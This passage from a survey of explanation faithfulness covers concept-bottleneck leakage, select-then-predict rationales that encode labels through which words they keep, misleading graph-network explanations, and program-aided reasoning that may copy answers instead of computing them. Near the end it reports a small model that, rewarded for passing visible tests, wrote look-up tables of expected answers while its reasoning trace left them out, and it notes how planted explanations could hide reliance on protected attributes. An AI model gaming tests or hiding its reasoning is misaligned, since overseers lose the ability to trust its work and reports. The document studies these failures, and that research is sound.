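The word "arbitrarily" depends on the labels being arbitrarily large. The model is wrong in the same 1% of cases before and after the correction, and only the size of its errors grows. Training with $L_{\text{int}}$ would also penalise this model heavily, because with only one concept, $L_{\text{int}}$ is exactly the loss after correcting it. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to the definition of benign leakage than to the training method. Still, someone would have a reason to correct the concept only in those 1% of cases.

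The weakness of $L_{\text{int}}$ is that it covers only the case in which every concept is correct. A real user might check three of fifty concepts, and fifty concepts allow about a quadrillion sets of corrections. Most of these mix true values with the encoder's predictions in combinations that the reader may never have received as input. Verghese and colleagues call harm from correcting every concept *endpoint* harm, and harm from correcting only some *partial* harm.

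To reduce partial harm, they add a *monotonic* loss. Let $\ell_S$ be the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$. Then

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big].$$

Training corrects a random set of concepts, then one more, and applies a penalty if the extra correction raises the loss. The penalty changes only the bypass and the reader. If it also changed the concept predictions, the model might reduce the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

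The experiment used 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and models with a 32-unit bypass, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Without $L_{\text{int}}$ or $L_{\text{mono}}$, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With $L_{\text{int}}$, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state, and the largest harm along the way averaged 0.0054. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ cut these figures to 51.4% and 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. Harm was greater for concept sets that left more of the label unexplained, which supports the view that incompleteness accounts for much of the harm.

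These harms are tiny. A rise of 0.0054 in this loss means the probability given to the right species typically fell by about half a percent of its value. Verghese and colleagues also counted an order as harmful if the average loss ever rose by more than a hundred-millionth, so the 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds. But these are averages over 2,374 test pictures, so small gains on some pictures can offset a large harm to another. Some of the harm may come from states that no user would create. Someone who changes a bird's wings to black would normally remove "brown" as well, but a random order can leave both in place.

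The benefit was tiny too. Correcting all fifty concepts barely changed the loss of a model trained with $L_{\text{int}}$, probably because the bypass already supplied most of what the reader needed. The labels for individual pictures are also noisy, so some of the corrections may have been wrong. Correcting concepts does little harm or good when a model hardly responds to them, so tests for harm also need to report how much the corrections help.

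### Language models with a concept layer

Text generation is an extreme case of incompleteness because no manageable list of concepts determines the next word. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes a related case, where a concept layer lets designers control properties of a whole protein while the model still generates it piece by piece.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to the language model Llama 3 8B. For news articles, the layer had only four concepts (world, sport, business and technology), so nearly all the information about the wording had to go through a bypass beside it. If the bypass also carries the topic, the final layer can ignore the four concept units.

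They therefore trained the bypass adversarially. A linear classifier learns to identify the concept from the bypass's output, while the bypass learns to produce outputs for which the classifier gives every concept the same probability. The classifier is not part of the finished model. This addresses localization directly by removing concept information from the bypass, where a user can't change it.

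Sun and colleagues tested whether the concept units controlled the text by setting one unit to a high value and the others to zero, then having the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier judged whether the text belonged to the chosen category.

| Type of text | Categories | Success with opponent | Success without opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% |
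| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% |

In both versions, the concept units identified the category of a text about equally well, with accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other. A developer who checked only concept accuracy would have missed that the units in one version had much less control over the output. The opponent had a cost for film reviews, where another language model found the generated text considerably less natural. (Its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is, rose from 59 to 116.)

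A linear opponent can miss information that a more complex classifier would find, as logistic regression did in the coin example. This matters less here because the layer that scores the next word is also linear and can't easily use such information. If a more powerful model replaced that layer, the opponent would need to be more powerful too.

Sun and colleagues also built a version for classifying text, which has no bypass but leaks information about the label during training. As in a label-free CBM, other models list the concepts and score how well they fit each text, but here they list concepts separately for each category. The method then sets the scores for concepts from every category but the text's own to zero. A positive restaurant review therefore gets zero for "overpriced", even if it complains about the price. Setting these scores to zero raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage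 points on average, roughly to the level of an ordinary language model, but it did so by putting the label into the concept scores that the model learns to reproduce.

This may have affected what the concepts mean. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the model for Yelp reviews, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. Another language model found a complaint about price in only 79% of those reviews. That model may have missed the complaint in some of the other 21%, but the "overpriced" score may also partly reflect whether a review is negative overall.

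Steerling-8B is another language model with a concept layer, and it also has 8 billion parameters. The San Francisco startup Guide Labs released it in February 2026 (Çelebi, 2026, *New Steerling-8B model can trace every single word back to its training*). Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". But the company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* lists three routes to the output: about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 that the model discovered by itself, and a residual for whatever remains. The residual bypasses the concepts, and after training, someone has to work out what the discovered ones mean, as with a SENN.

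Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module, on text held out from training. Measuring contributions is more informative than the bird experiment's comparison of the largest weights. But the figure doesn't separate named concepts from discovered ones, and an average can hide the cases that matter most. If the concepts support "yes" and "no" almost equally, the residual can decide between them even if it contributes very little to the total.

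## Can a model signal its answer by which part of the input it selects?

Most of the leaks described so far went through real-valued scores or extra units beside them. *Select-then-predict* models have neither. A *selector* (the encoder) reads a text and keeps some of its words, and a *predictor* (the reader) works out the label from those words alone. The intermediate is an excerpt of the text. It is discrete and readable, as a program is, which makes this the neural design closest to a program.

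Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a pair on beer reviews whose writers had also rated the beer's look, smell and palate. Nobody told the selector which words to keep. During training it samples a selection $z$, where $z_t$ is 1 if it keeps word $t$ and 0 if it drops it, and both networks adjust to lower the average of

$$(\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

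The first term is the error in the predicted rating. The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes each word kept, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalizes each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

For ratings of the beer's look, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing it. For the words that an attention-based network weighted most heavily, the figure was 80.6%. So the excerpts were plausible, but this test can't show how the predictor used them.

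Here too, words outside the excerpt never reach the predictor, a guarantee that *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls "certification of exclusion". But the selector reads the whole review, so its choice of excerpt can depend on any word in it.

### A comma for "positive"

Suppose half of a set of reviews are positive, and every review contains a comma and ends with a full stop. The selector has learned to classify the reviews by itself. It keeps the first comma when a review is positive and the final full stop when it is negative.

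Given "Pours a lovely amber, with a thick head.", the selector passes only the comma to the predictor, which outputs "positive". Given "Flat, and it smells of wet cardboard.", it passes only the full stop, and the predictor outputs "negative". The predictor is right whenever the selector has classified the review correctly, but the excerpt explains nothing about the label. Every review contains a comma, so the presence of one carries 0 bits about the label, while the selector's choice of which mark to keep carries 1 bit.

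The training loss favours this code. Keeping a six-word phrase from the middle of a review adds $6\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$ to the loss, while keeping a comma adds only $\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$. If both lead to the right label, the comma gives the lower loss, so a penalty meant to make excerpts easy to read favours uninformative ones. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The best jointly trained solution keeps at most one feature if the input determines the label, there are at least as many input features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of features kept.

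The beer reviews averaged 145 words, and choosing one word out of 145 can convey up to 7.2 bits, which is plenty for such a code.

### Codes in trained models

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this failure *degeneration*. They provoked it by giving the selector the output of a classifier that had been given the whole review. The selectors kept about eight words per review, and a separate classifier was trained on the words each selector left out. A classifier given the whole review was right 87.1% of the time.

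| Selector | Accuracy from the excerpt | Accuracy from the discarded text |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Given the classifier's answer | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Given the answer, with a penalty on the discarded text | 85.3% | 73.6% |

When the selector had access to the answer, the predictor reached almost full accuracy from the eight words it selected. Yet the discarded text was more useful for predicting the answer than the text left after removing eight words at random, so the selector had probably failed to pick the phrases that indicated the answer. The classifier for the discarded text may also have picked up the code from the gaps, since a missing comma can signal the answer as well as a selected one. On longer reviews that covered several aspects of a beer, 68% of this selector's words came from the relevant sentences, compared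 with 86% for the original design.

The original design showed signs of degeneration without any such help. When Yu and colleagues required very short excerpts, it tended to keep colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". They suspect that the two networks had divided the colours between the two labels. This evidence is weaker, because colour is a good reason to like or dislike a beer's appearance.

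Jethani and colleagues found a clearer case when they tested L2X, an earlier method that trains a selector and a predictor together, on the MNIST digits. They let the selector keep only one pixel of each picture. The predictor still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole picture. The brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit that reliably. But each picture has 784 pixels, so the choice of pixel can convey up to 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits.

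To test this, they trained a new classifier, EVAL-X, on random selections in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being kept. Random selections contain no code, so EVAL-X could learn to use only the pixels' values. When given the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. That figure may be somewhat too low, because the pictures in EVAL-X's training had about half their pixels and almost never just one.

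The same thing happened on chest x-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. Three jointly trained methods were right at least 73% of the time with their own predictors. Given the patches those methods selected, EVAL-X was right only 52% to 54% of the time, which is close to chance because about half the x-rays showed the condition.

### Why the excerpt misleads people

The comma is an example of what Jacovi and Goldberg call a Trojan explanation, and it counts as faithful by the usual standard. They argue that this standard leaves out what people infer from an excerpt. A reader may take the excerpt for a summary that the model made first and then used to decide, or for evidence that the model gathered to support a decision it had already made from the full text. Select-then-predict training ensures neither. The selector can reach its own decision before it selects anything,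 a process they call "predict-select-predict".

In their example of a dominant selector, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it predicts "negative" and passes on the word "disappointed". A person would think the model had made an innocent mistake by giving too much weight to that word. But the output would have been positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

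Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether trained models could be signaling their decisions through which words they select. They trained a classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and colleagues' design, the classifier correctly predicted 69% of the decisions on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% on news articles sorted into four topics, where chance is 25%.

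They ran the same check on FRESH, which trains the selector first and the predictor afterwards (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*). The figures fell to 54% and 35%. None of this proves that a predictor used the positions. Reviewers may put praise and complaints in different places, and a selector that picks out both for their content would produce the same pattern.

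### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, made the idea precise. Let $v$ be a set of positions in the input, $X_v$ the values at those positions, and $E_v$ a variable that is 1 if the selector chose exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. An explanation is *encoding* if, for some of the excerpts $(v, a)$ that it produces,

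$$I(Y; E_v \mid X_v = a) > 0.$$

A selector encodes the label when its choice of positions gives information about the label beyond what the values at those positions give. Suppose the fifth position holds a comma, and both labels are equally likely given that comma. If the selector chooses the comma only when the label is positive, its choice reveals the label. A selector that always keeps the same positions can't encode anything, because its choice never varies.

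The definition also covers explanations that look reasonable. Puli and colleagues wrote reviews that give one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie, then end either with "that is it" or with a remark that the two adjectives should be swapped. A selector that keeps only the adjective that applies to the movie seems to have found the right word, but it leaves out the ending that determined which adjective applied.

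Suppose the adjective that applies predicts the label 90% of the time, the other one is irrelevant, and both endings are equally common. Someone who sees only the movie's adjective, not the ending, can predict the label with $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%$ accuracy. Someone who also knows that the selector chose this adjective can reach 90%. The extra 20 points come from information about the ending, which the excerpt leaves out.

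Puli and colleagues gave such reviews to the language model Llama 3 and asked it for the sentiment and all the words it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied but omitted the ending. (Llama 3 is not a select-then-predict model, but the definition applies to any explanation that picks out parts of the input.) Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. In a patient with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest x-ray is more informative about the risk of death. An explanation that shows only the scan omits the troponin result that made the scan more informative.

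### Graph networks that select irrelevant nodes

The same design exists for graphs, which are nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A *self-explainable graph network* selects a small part of a graph and classifies the whole graph from that part. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) found limitations both in these networks and in the measures of their faithfulness. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proved that five such designs can reach the lowest possible loss while selecting nodes unrelated to the label.

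The simplest task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. A network's selector can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to check which node it received.

Azzolin and colleagues first planted such explanations on purpose. For one task, they turned sentences from film reviews into graphs, added a comma and a full stop to each as separate nodes, and trained networks to select punctuation as the explanation. This is almost exactly the code in the beer example. One network classified 82.6% of the sentences correctly, compared with 84.0% after ordinary training, and its selections matched the planted ones almost perfectly. On pictures of digits, planting a code in the background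 raised another network's accuracy from 42% to 95%, presumably because the code was easier to learn than a faithful selection. A company that controls its model's training could use the same method to hide the model's reliance on a protected attribute.

Similar explanations appeared without being planted when Azzolin and colleagues trained each design with its normal loss and tuned it to favour small selections. One network classified 98.9% of the red and blue graphs correctly while selecting green and violet nodes. Another reached 82.5% accuracy on the film reviews while selecting punctuation and words such as "the". But this was far from universal. On the same reviews, a third network consistently selected emotional words, and on the digit pictures one design selected the digit while another selected background.

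Common tests of faithfulness miss many of these cases. One test deletes everything outside the explanation and checks whether the output stays the same. Suppose a graph has six red nodes and four blue ones, and the network selects the green node as its explanation. Deleting everything else leaves no red or blue nodes, so blue is still not ahead. The network selects green again, and the explanation passes.

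Azzolin and colleagues' own test, the *Extension Sufficiency Test*, keeps the explanation and deletes different parts of the rest of the graph. If it deletes three red nodes, blue leads by four to three and the output changes, even though the green node, the supposed explanation, is still there. With 50 attempts per graph, the test rejected about half of the planted explanations in the red and blue task and at least 94% of those for digits and molecules. It can also reject a good explanation just because the altered graph is unlike anything in the training data, and it can't detect irrelevant nodes included alongside the relevant ones.

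### Penalising what the selector leaves out

Yu and colleagues added a third network that tries to predict the label from the discarded text, and they penalised the selector when that network succeeded. This works against the comma code, because a selector that keeps only a comma leaves "lovely" and "thick head" in the discarded text. In the beer experiment, the penalty reduced accuracy on the discarded text from 85.8% to 73.6% and the predictor's accuracy by 1.7 points. On the longer reviews, the share of selected words that came from the relevant sentences rose from 68% to 86%.

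The penalty doesn't work against the hidden ending. If the selector keeps the adjective that applies to the movie, the discarded text consists of the irrelevant adjective and the ending, which together contain no information about the label. Puli and colleagues prove that an evaluation based on the discarded input gives this kind of encoding explanation a perfect score. Azzolin and colleagues add that the penalty rewards a selector for including anything that happens to correlate with the label. The network that highlighted punctuation in film reviews already had a similar safeguard.

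### Training the predictor on random selections

Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent the selector from encoding the answer in its selections. It trains the predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does, and trains the selector to do well with that predictor. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so it can't learn that a selected comma means "positive". On MNIST, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. EVAL-X is trained the same way as REAL-X's predictor, which favours REAL-X in the comparison. But two radiologists who ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest x-rays also clearly preferred REAL-X, giving it an average rank of 1.08.

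A selector that may keep only a little of the input can still exploit such a predictor. In the movie example, a predictor trained on random selections learns that a lone adjective predicts the label 70% of the time, so it outputs the label that the adjective suggests. If the selector always passes on the adjective that applies, the predictor is right 90% of the time. No other single word or ending does better, so training favours an excerpt that leaves out the ending. Puli and colleagues confirmed this with composite pictures in which a colour patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. REAL-X, limited to one of the four patches, selected the relevant animal and left out the colour in every case. Allowing a second patch would make it possible to select both.

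For some tasks, training the predictor on random selections also gives it wrongly labeled examples. If the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red, for example, randomly deleting nodes can reverse the true answer while the training label stays the same.

Puli and colleagues' own measure, STRIPE-X, takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a large multiple of the information quantity used to define encoding. If the multiple is large enough, every explanation that encodes ranks below every one that doesn't. This guarantee assumes exact probabilities, but in practice other trained models must estimate them.

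Jacovi and Goldberg propose giving up the bottleneck instead. In *predict-select-verify*, the model decides from the full text, and the selector then looks for an excerpt that leads the same predictor to the same decision. The choice of excerpt can't influence the answer, because the model has already decided. The excerpt shows that certain words support the decision, which is a much weaker claim than that the decision depends on them.

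Making the intermediate discrete therefore isn't enough to prevent leakage. Rounding a score removes the encoder's confidence, but a selector still chooses among a vast number of possible excerpts, and joint training lets the predictor learn what each choice stands for. Training the predictor separately on random selections prevents a private code, but the selector can still compute an answer first and then choose whatever will lead the predictor to it. A Python interpreter is an extreme case of this separation. Its rules were fixed before the language model wrote anything, so training can't make it treat a comma as "positive". But the model can still work out the answer itself and write a program that only prints it, such as `print(5)`.

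## How does a program written by a language model explain an answer?

In *program-aided reasoning*, a language model writes a program for a question, and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed nearly identical versions in the same month. Both groups wanted to improve accuracy, because language models of the time could usually break a problem into sensible steps but often got the arithmetic wrong. Lyu and colleagues followed two months later with *Faithful Chain-of-Thought*, and argued that such a program is also a faithful explanation of the answer it produces.

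### Janet's eggs

Gao and colleagues put a few worked examples before each question. Each example pairs a question with a program but omits the answer, so the model writes only a program, which Python then runs. Chen and colleagues use a similar prompt, which includes this question from GSM8K: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make every day? The table goes through the program line by line.

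| Line | Value after it runs | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `total_eggs = 16` | 16 | the question |
| `eaten_eggs = 3` | 3 | the question |
| `baked_eggs = 4` | 4 | the question |
| `sold_eggs = total_eggs - eaten_eggs - baked_eggs` | 9 | Python subtracts |
| `dollars_per_egg = 2` | 2 | the question |
| `ans = sold_eggs * dollars_per_egg` | 18 | Python multiplies |

The numbers 9 and 18 are not in the program, so Python must have computed them. The language model's part was to copy four numbers from the question and decide that Janet sells whatever is left after breakfast and baking. A person can check those choices against the question or change one of them. If Janet eats two eggs instead of three, replacing the 3 with a 2 and running the program again gives 20.

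Programs can also handle calculations that a model is very unlikely to get right in prose. A loop of 50 additions takes a few lines of code. A model that writes out all 50, and gets each one right 90% of the time, will finish without a mistake less than 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues also let their programs use SymPy, a Python library that solves equations. For a question about an unknown interest rate, the program defines the rate as a variable, sets up the equation it must satisfy, and calls the library to solve it.

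Lyu and colleagues have the model first split the question into sub-questions, which it writes as comments. Each comment also lists the earlier sub-questions it depends on and the words of the original question that support it. Below each comment, the model writes code to answer that sub-question. It writes Python for arithmetic problems, Datalog (a language of facts and rules) for some general-knowledge questions, and PDDL (a planning language) for kitchen robot tasks. For questions about families, a small solver applies fixed rules, such as that a daughter's son is a grandson.

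### Accuracy in 2022 and use in 2026

All three groups used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, which is different from the coding agent OpenAI now calls Codex. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly when it wrote its steps in prose and when it wrote a program.

| Questions | Measured by | Prose | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gao and colleagues | 65.6% | 72.0% |
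| GSM8K | Chen and colleagues | 63.1% | 71.6% |
| GSM8K | Lyu and colleagues | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| GSM-HARD, with large numbers | Gao and colleagues | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| FinQA, on finance | Chen and colleagues | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| CLUTRR, on family relationships | Lyu and colleagues | 40.8% | 58.9% |
| StrategyQA, on general knowledge | Lyu and colleagues | 73.2% | 63.0% |

GSM-HARD is GSM8K with one number in each question replaced by a random number of up to seven digits. Gao and colleagues made most of its answer key by putting the new numbers into programs that had solved the original questions, which may slightly favour their own method. But arithmetic seems to be the main reason for the gap, because in 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's prose steps were nearly identical for the original question and the harder one.

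These figures are out of date. With GPT-4, Chen and colleagues got 97.2% on GSM8K when the model wrote programs and 92.0% when it reasoned in prose, so the advantage of programs on grade-school problems was already shrinking.

The older results show that Codex often needed the interpreter to reach the right answer. It got only 19.7% of GSM8K right when it had to answer immediately, and 23.2% when Gao and colleagues had it write a program and then state the result without running it. When Python ran the programs, it got 72.0%. So for roughly half the questions, the program led to a right answer that the model couldn't state even after writing the program. Since Codex could seldom produce the answer by itself, it had little to copy into the program, and a correct program from 2022 had therefore usually computed its result. We can't infer the same for a current reasoning model, which can often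 solve the problem in its *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before the program.

Lyu and colleagues also removed the solver and had the model predict the answer itself. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K but rose by 2.9 points on the kitchen-robot task. The answer to a robot task is a list of actions, and each action corresponds directly to a step the model has already written, so the planner has little left to compute.

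Running model-written code is now routine. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys early work such as PAL and Program of Thoughts, as well as agents such as Claude Code and the present-day Codex. These agents write code, run it, read the results and revise it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar loop for logic problems, in which systems use feedback from the solver to correct faulty translations.

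Running a program does not make an agent like this faithful by construction, because the agent reads the program's output along with everything else in its context and then writes the final reply itself. Chen and colleagues' method already had this gap for one set of multiple-choice questions. In a question about when two trains meet, the program returns 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., and the language model must convert this to 1:03 p.m. and choose an option. The program explains the 2.05, but the model chooses the option by ordinary chain-of-thought.

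Voting over many programs also complicates the explanation, because the answer depends on all of them. Gao and colleagues raised their GSM8K accuracy to 80.4% by sampling 40 programs per question and taking the most common answer. If 22 programs return the answer 18 and the rest return something else, a user who sees only one of the 22 can follow how it reached 18 but can't see the disagreement.

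### A checked comparison and an unchecked number

If an interpreter runs a single program and the system returns whatever comes out, then the answer depends on the question only through the program. The calculation is also correct, in the narrow sense that Python subtracts and multiplies properly. It needn't make sense. One GSM-HARD question has a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, of which more than nine million are red, and asks how many are yellow. A correct program returns −46,593,607. (The model's prose answer was also a negative number of cars, but the wrong one.)

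The guarantee assumes that the program has no other source of information. If a program can open files or fetch web pages, its answer may depend on their contents, and the program's text alone no longer accounts for it. Chen and colleagues blocked their programs from importing extra modules for safety, for example to stop the model from deleting files, but the restriction also helps keep the explanation complete.

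Lyu and colleagues have an example that separates what the solver checks from what it takes on trust. The question is whether a pear would sink in water. It mentions no numbers, so the language model has to supply them. It recalls that a pear's density is 0.6 and water's is 1, and writes both down as facts. In simplified form, the program is:

```
density("pear", 0.6).
density("water", 1).
sinks :- density("pear", p), density("water", w), p > w.
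```

The solver compares 0.6 with 1, finds that the pear is less dense, and returns "no". Nobody has to trust the model about the comparison. But the 0.6 came from the model's memory, and the solver doesn't check it. Given 1.6, it would have returned "yes".

The density may not be the reason for the model's answer. The model might already associate pears with floating and choose a density that fits, since any number below 1 gives that result. The program and the solver's answer would be the same either way. A person could check the 0.6 by looking up the density of a pear, but that wouldn't show whether the model started from the density or from the conclusion.

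Translating a problem into a formal language like this is known as *formalization*, and the three groups' guarantees cover only the steps after it. Gao and colleagues guarantee an accurate answer only if the steps in the program are right. *Logic-LM* (2023), which applies a similar method to logic problems, promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Faithfulness doesn't need that condition, because a program with 1.6 in it still shows exactly how it reached its wrong answer. The formulation determines whether the program is about the right problem.

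Lyu and colleagues concede that the translation step is opaque and leave open whether it can be made more faithful. They recommend having people evaluate whether the generated reasoning is correct. Some comments in the programs already help with this. In the program for a GSM8K question about omelettes, the label "External knowledge" marks the lines that rely on facts from outside the question. A reader has to look up those facts but can check the other lines against the question.

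In practice, errors also come from the language model, since the interpreter runs even a faulty program exactly as written. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on numerical questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program had the right calculation but gave a variable the wrong value, and in 33% it had the right values but the wrong calculation. Another 15% had both faults, and the remaining 5% turned out to be correct.

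A solver may not help at all on questions like the one about the pear. StrategyQA was the only one of the ten tests on which Lyu and colleagues' method did worse than prose. They report on DebugML that the gap grew when they replaced Codex with GPT-4. The method's accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 63.0% to 54.0%, although its accuracy on GSM8K rose to 95.0%. With Codex, the method probably did worse than prose mainly because the model's training data included little Datalog. Among the questions that prose got right and the method got wrong, 29% of the errors were in the syntax, and only 10% came from recalling a fact incorrectly. But Lyu and colleagues point out that the hard part of many StrategyQA questions is finding the right facts and connecting them, which a solver can do little to help with.

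### The parts of a concept model in a program

A program has counterparts for most of the parts of a concept bottleneck model.

| Part | Bird classifier | Janet's eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | photograph | word problem |
| Encoder | image network | language model |
| Named items | features such as wing colour | variables such as `eaten_eggs` |
| Their values | 112 scores | 16, 3, 4 and 2 |
| Rule that combines them | weights, fixed after training | a formula, new for each question |
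| Reader | one layer of the network | Python interpreter |
| Correction | replace a score and recompute | replace a number and rerun |

When a language model writes a program, it acts as the encoder and supplies the rule as well as the values, whereas in the bird classifier the rule is part of the reader. This makes a program more like a self-explaining neural network (SENN) than a CBM, because a SENN computes both its concepts and their relevances from the input. The weakness is also similar, since a language model can solve the problem itself and write a program that contains only the result, just as a SENN can do all its classifying in the relevances.

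Using an interpreter to process the language model's output is much safer than using a neural network, because the interpreter's rules never change and so it can't develop a private code with the model. Training can still change which programs the model writes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a small model, Gemma3-4B, that was trained to program with rewards for passing tests it could see. It often wrote look-up tables that returned the answers the tests expected. The table was visible in the program, but after ordinary training the model's reasoning trace tended to contain only generic remarks about debugging and didn't mention the table.

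A programmer can trace how a program reaches its output because the program's symbols have public meanings. If `0.93` and `0.97` lead to different outputs, some line of the code must treat them differently, perhaps by testing whether a number is above 0.95, and a programmer can find that line. A programmer can also inspect the weights of a concept model's reader, but they don't reveal what information from the photograph a score of 0.93 carries.

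The wording of variable names and comments affects which program the language model writes, but not what that program does when Python runs it. When Gao and colleagues replaced the names in their examples with single letters, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%. Adding comments that explained the letters raised it to 69.0%.

An auditor can examine a CBM's concepts and weights once and know how it will combine the scores for every later photograph. A language model writes a new program for each question, so the auditor has to read each one. But a program isn't limited to a list of concepts drawn up in advance. When Janet's problem needs a variable for baked eggs, the model can create one. An incomplete concept set makes a CBM more likely to leak, and programs largely avoid this cause of leakage, at least when the missing pieces can be written as variables and rules.

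Programs also have no length limit. A layer of 112 yes-or-no values holds at most 112 bits. Janet's program has about 140 characters and could hold more than 900 bits, since a character from an ordinary keyboard can carry up to 6.6 bits. A program's size therefore can't rule out a hidden answer. A reader has to understand what the program does, which is easy when it is six lines long but may not be when it runs to hundreds of lines.

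A program doesn't have to spell out its steps. When Gao and colleagues used examples that put the whole solution on one line, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`, accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 47.8%, so a developer in 2022 who wanted correct answers had a reason to prefer programs with named steps. But if a model can produce the answer without those steps, the shortest correct program it can write just prints the answer.

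### Ways around the computation

The interpreter closes off private codes, but it leaves several routes by which the answer could come from somewhere other than the computation on display:

- The model can copy the answer. It solves Janet's problem in its reasoning trace and writes `print(18)`. Amonkar and colleagues call such a program *hard-coded*, and describe an answer that a program takes over from the trace as *inherited*. Their definition also covers a program that sets up a solver properly and then ignores the solver's result.
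- It can fix a decision in the source. Suppose the task is to find a time for a meeting, and the trace has already settled on 10:30. The program could search the whole day, but the model has it search only the half hour from 10:30. The solver then confirms a slot that it had no chance to reject. Amonkar and colleagues count such a program as *partly fixed* if the trace shows that the model made the choice in order to reproduce its own answer. In a planning problem, the equivalent is to write the actions or their preconditions so that they impose an order the model has already chosen.
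- It can choose the premises or constants to suit a conclusion, as with a pear's density. Here the solver does compute the answer, and every line may be true, but the model could have selected the facts after deciding what they should prove.
- Comments can mislead. The interpreter skips them, so a comment can describe a calculation that the code below it doesn't perform. They can also influence the code, because the language model reads its own comments as it writes the next line. Chen and colleagues noticed that without worked examples, their model sometimes did its reasoning in comments instead of in the program. They countered this by making the `#` sign, which starts a comment in Python, slightly less likely.
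- The program can call a neural network. A line such as `is_positive = ask_model(review)` runs like any other, and the interpreter will use the result correctly. But a network now computes part of the answer, and the program shows only what went into that network and what came out.

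## Do these programs compute their answers or copy them?

A program can output a correct answer either by computing it or by returning one that the language model wrote into the code. Telling which happened requires comparing the program with the reasoning trace that the model wrote first. Amonkar and colleagues did this in November 2026 for 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models. The models usually solved the problem in the trace, and their programs usually solved it again.

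The problems came from four datasets, 100 from each. The task in Calendar Scheduling is to find a time when several people are free, and in Meeting Planning it is to plan a route around a city to meet as many friends as possible. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and the task in BlocksWorld is to find a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B wrote two programs for each problem. One was in Python, where the model has to program the search for a solution. The other was in a declarative language, where the program states what counts as a solution and a solver looks for one. The declarative programs used PDDL for BlocksWorld and Z3, a constraint solver, for the other problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote one program per problem. The study leaves out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because their developers show at most a summary of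 the models' reasoning.

Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, labelled the traces and the programs. Its program labels matched the reference labels in 57 of 60 cases. This agreement is limited evidence that Gemma's labels are accurate, because a second model wrote 20 of the reference labels, and the human who checked the other 40 had seen Gemma's evidence.

### Solving the problem in the trace

Amonkar and colleagues call it *solver-like behavior* when the trace does the solver's job by assigning, testing or ruling out values for the unknowns. Restating the question or planning the code doesn't count.

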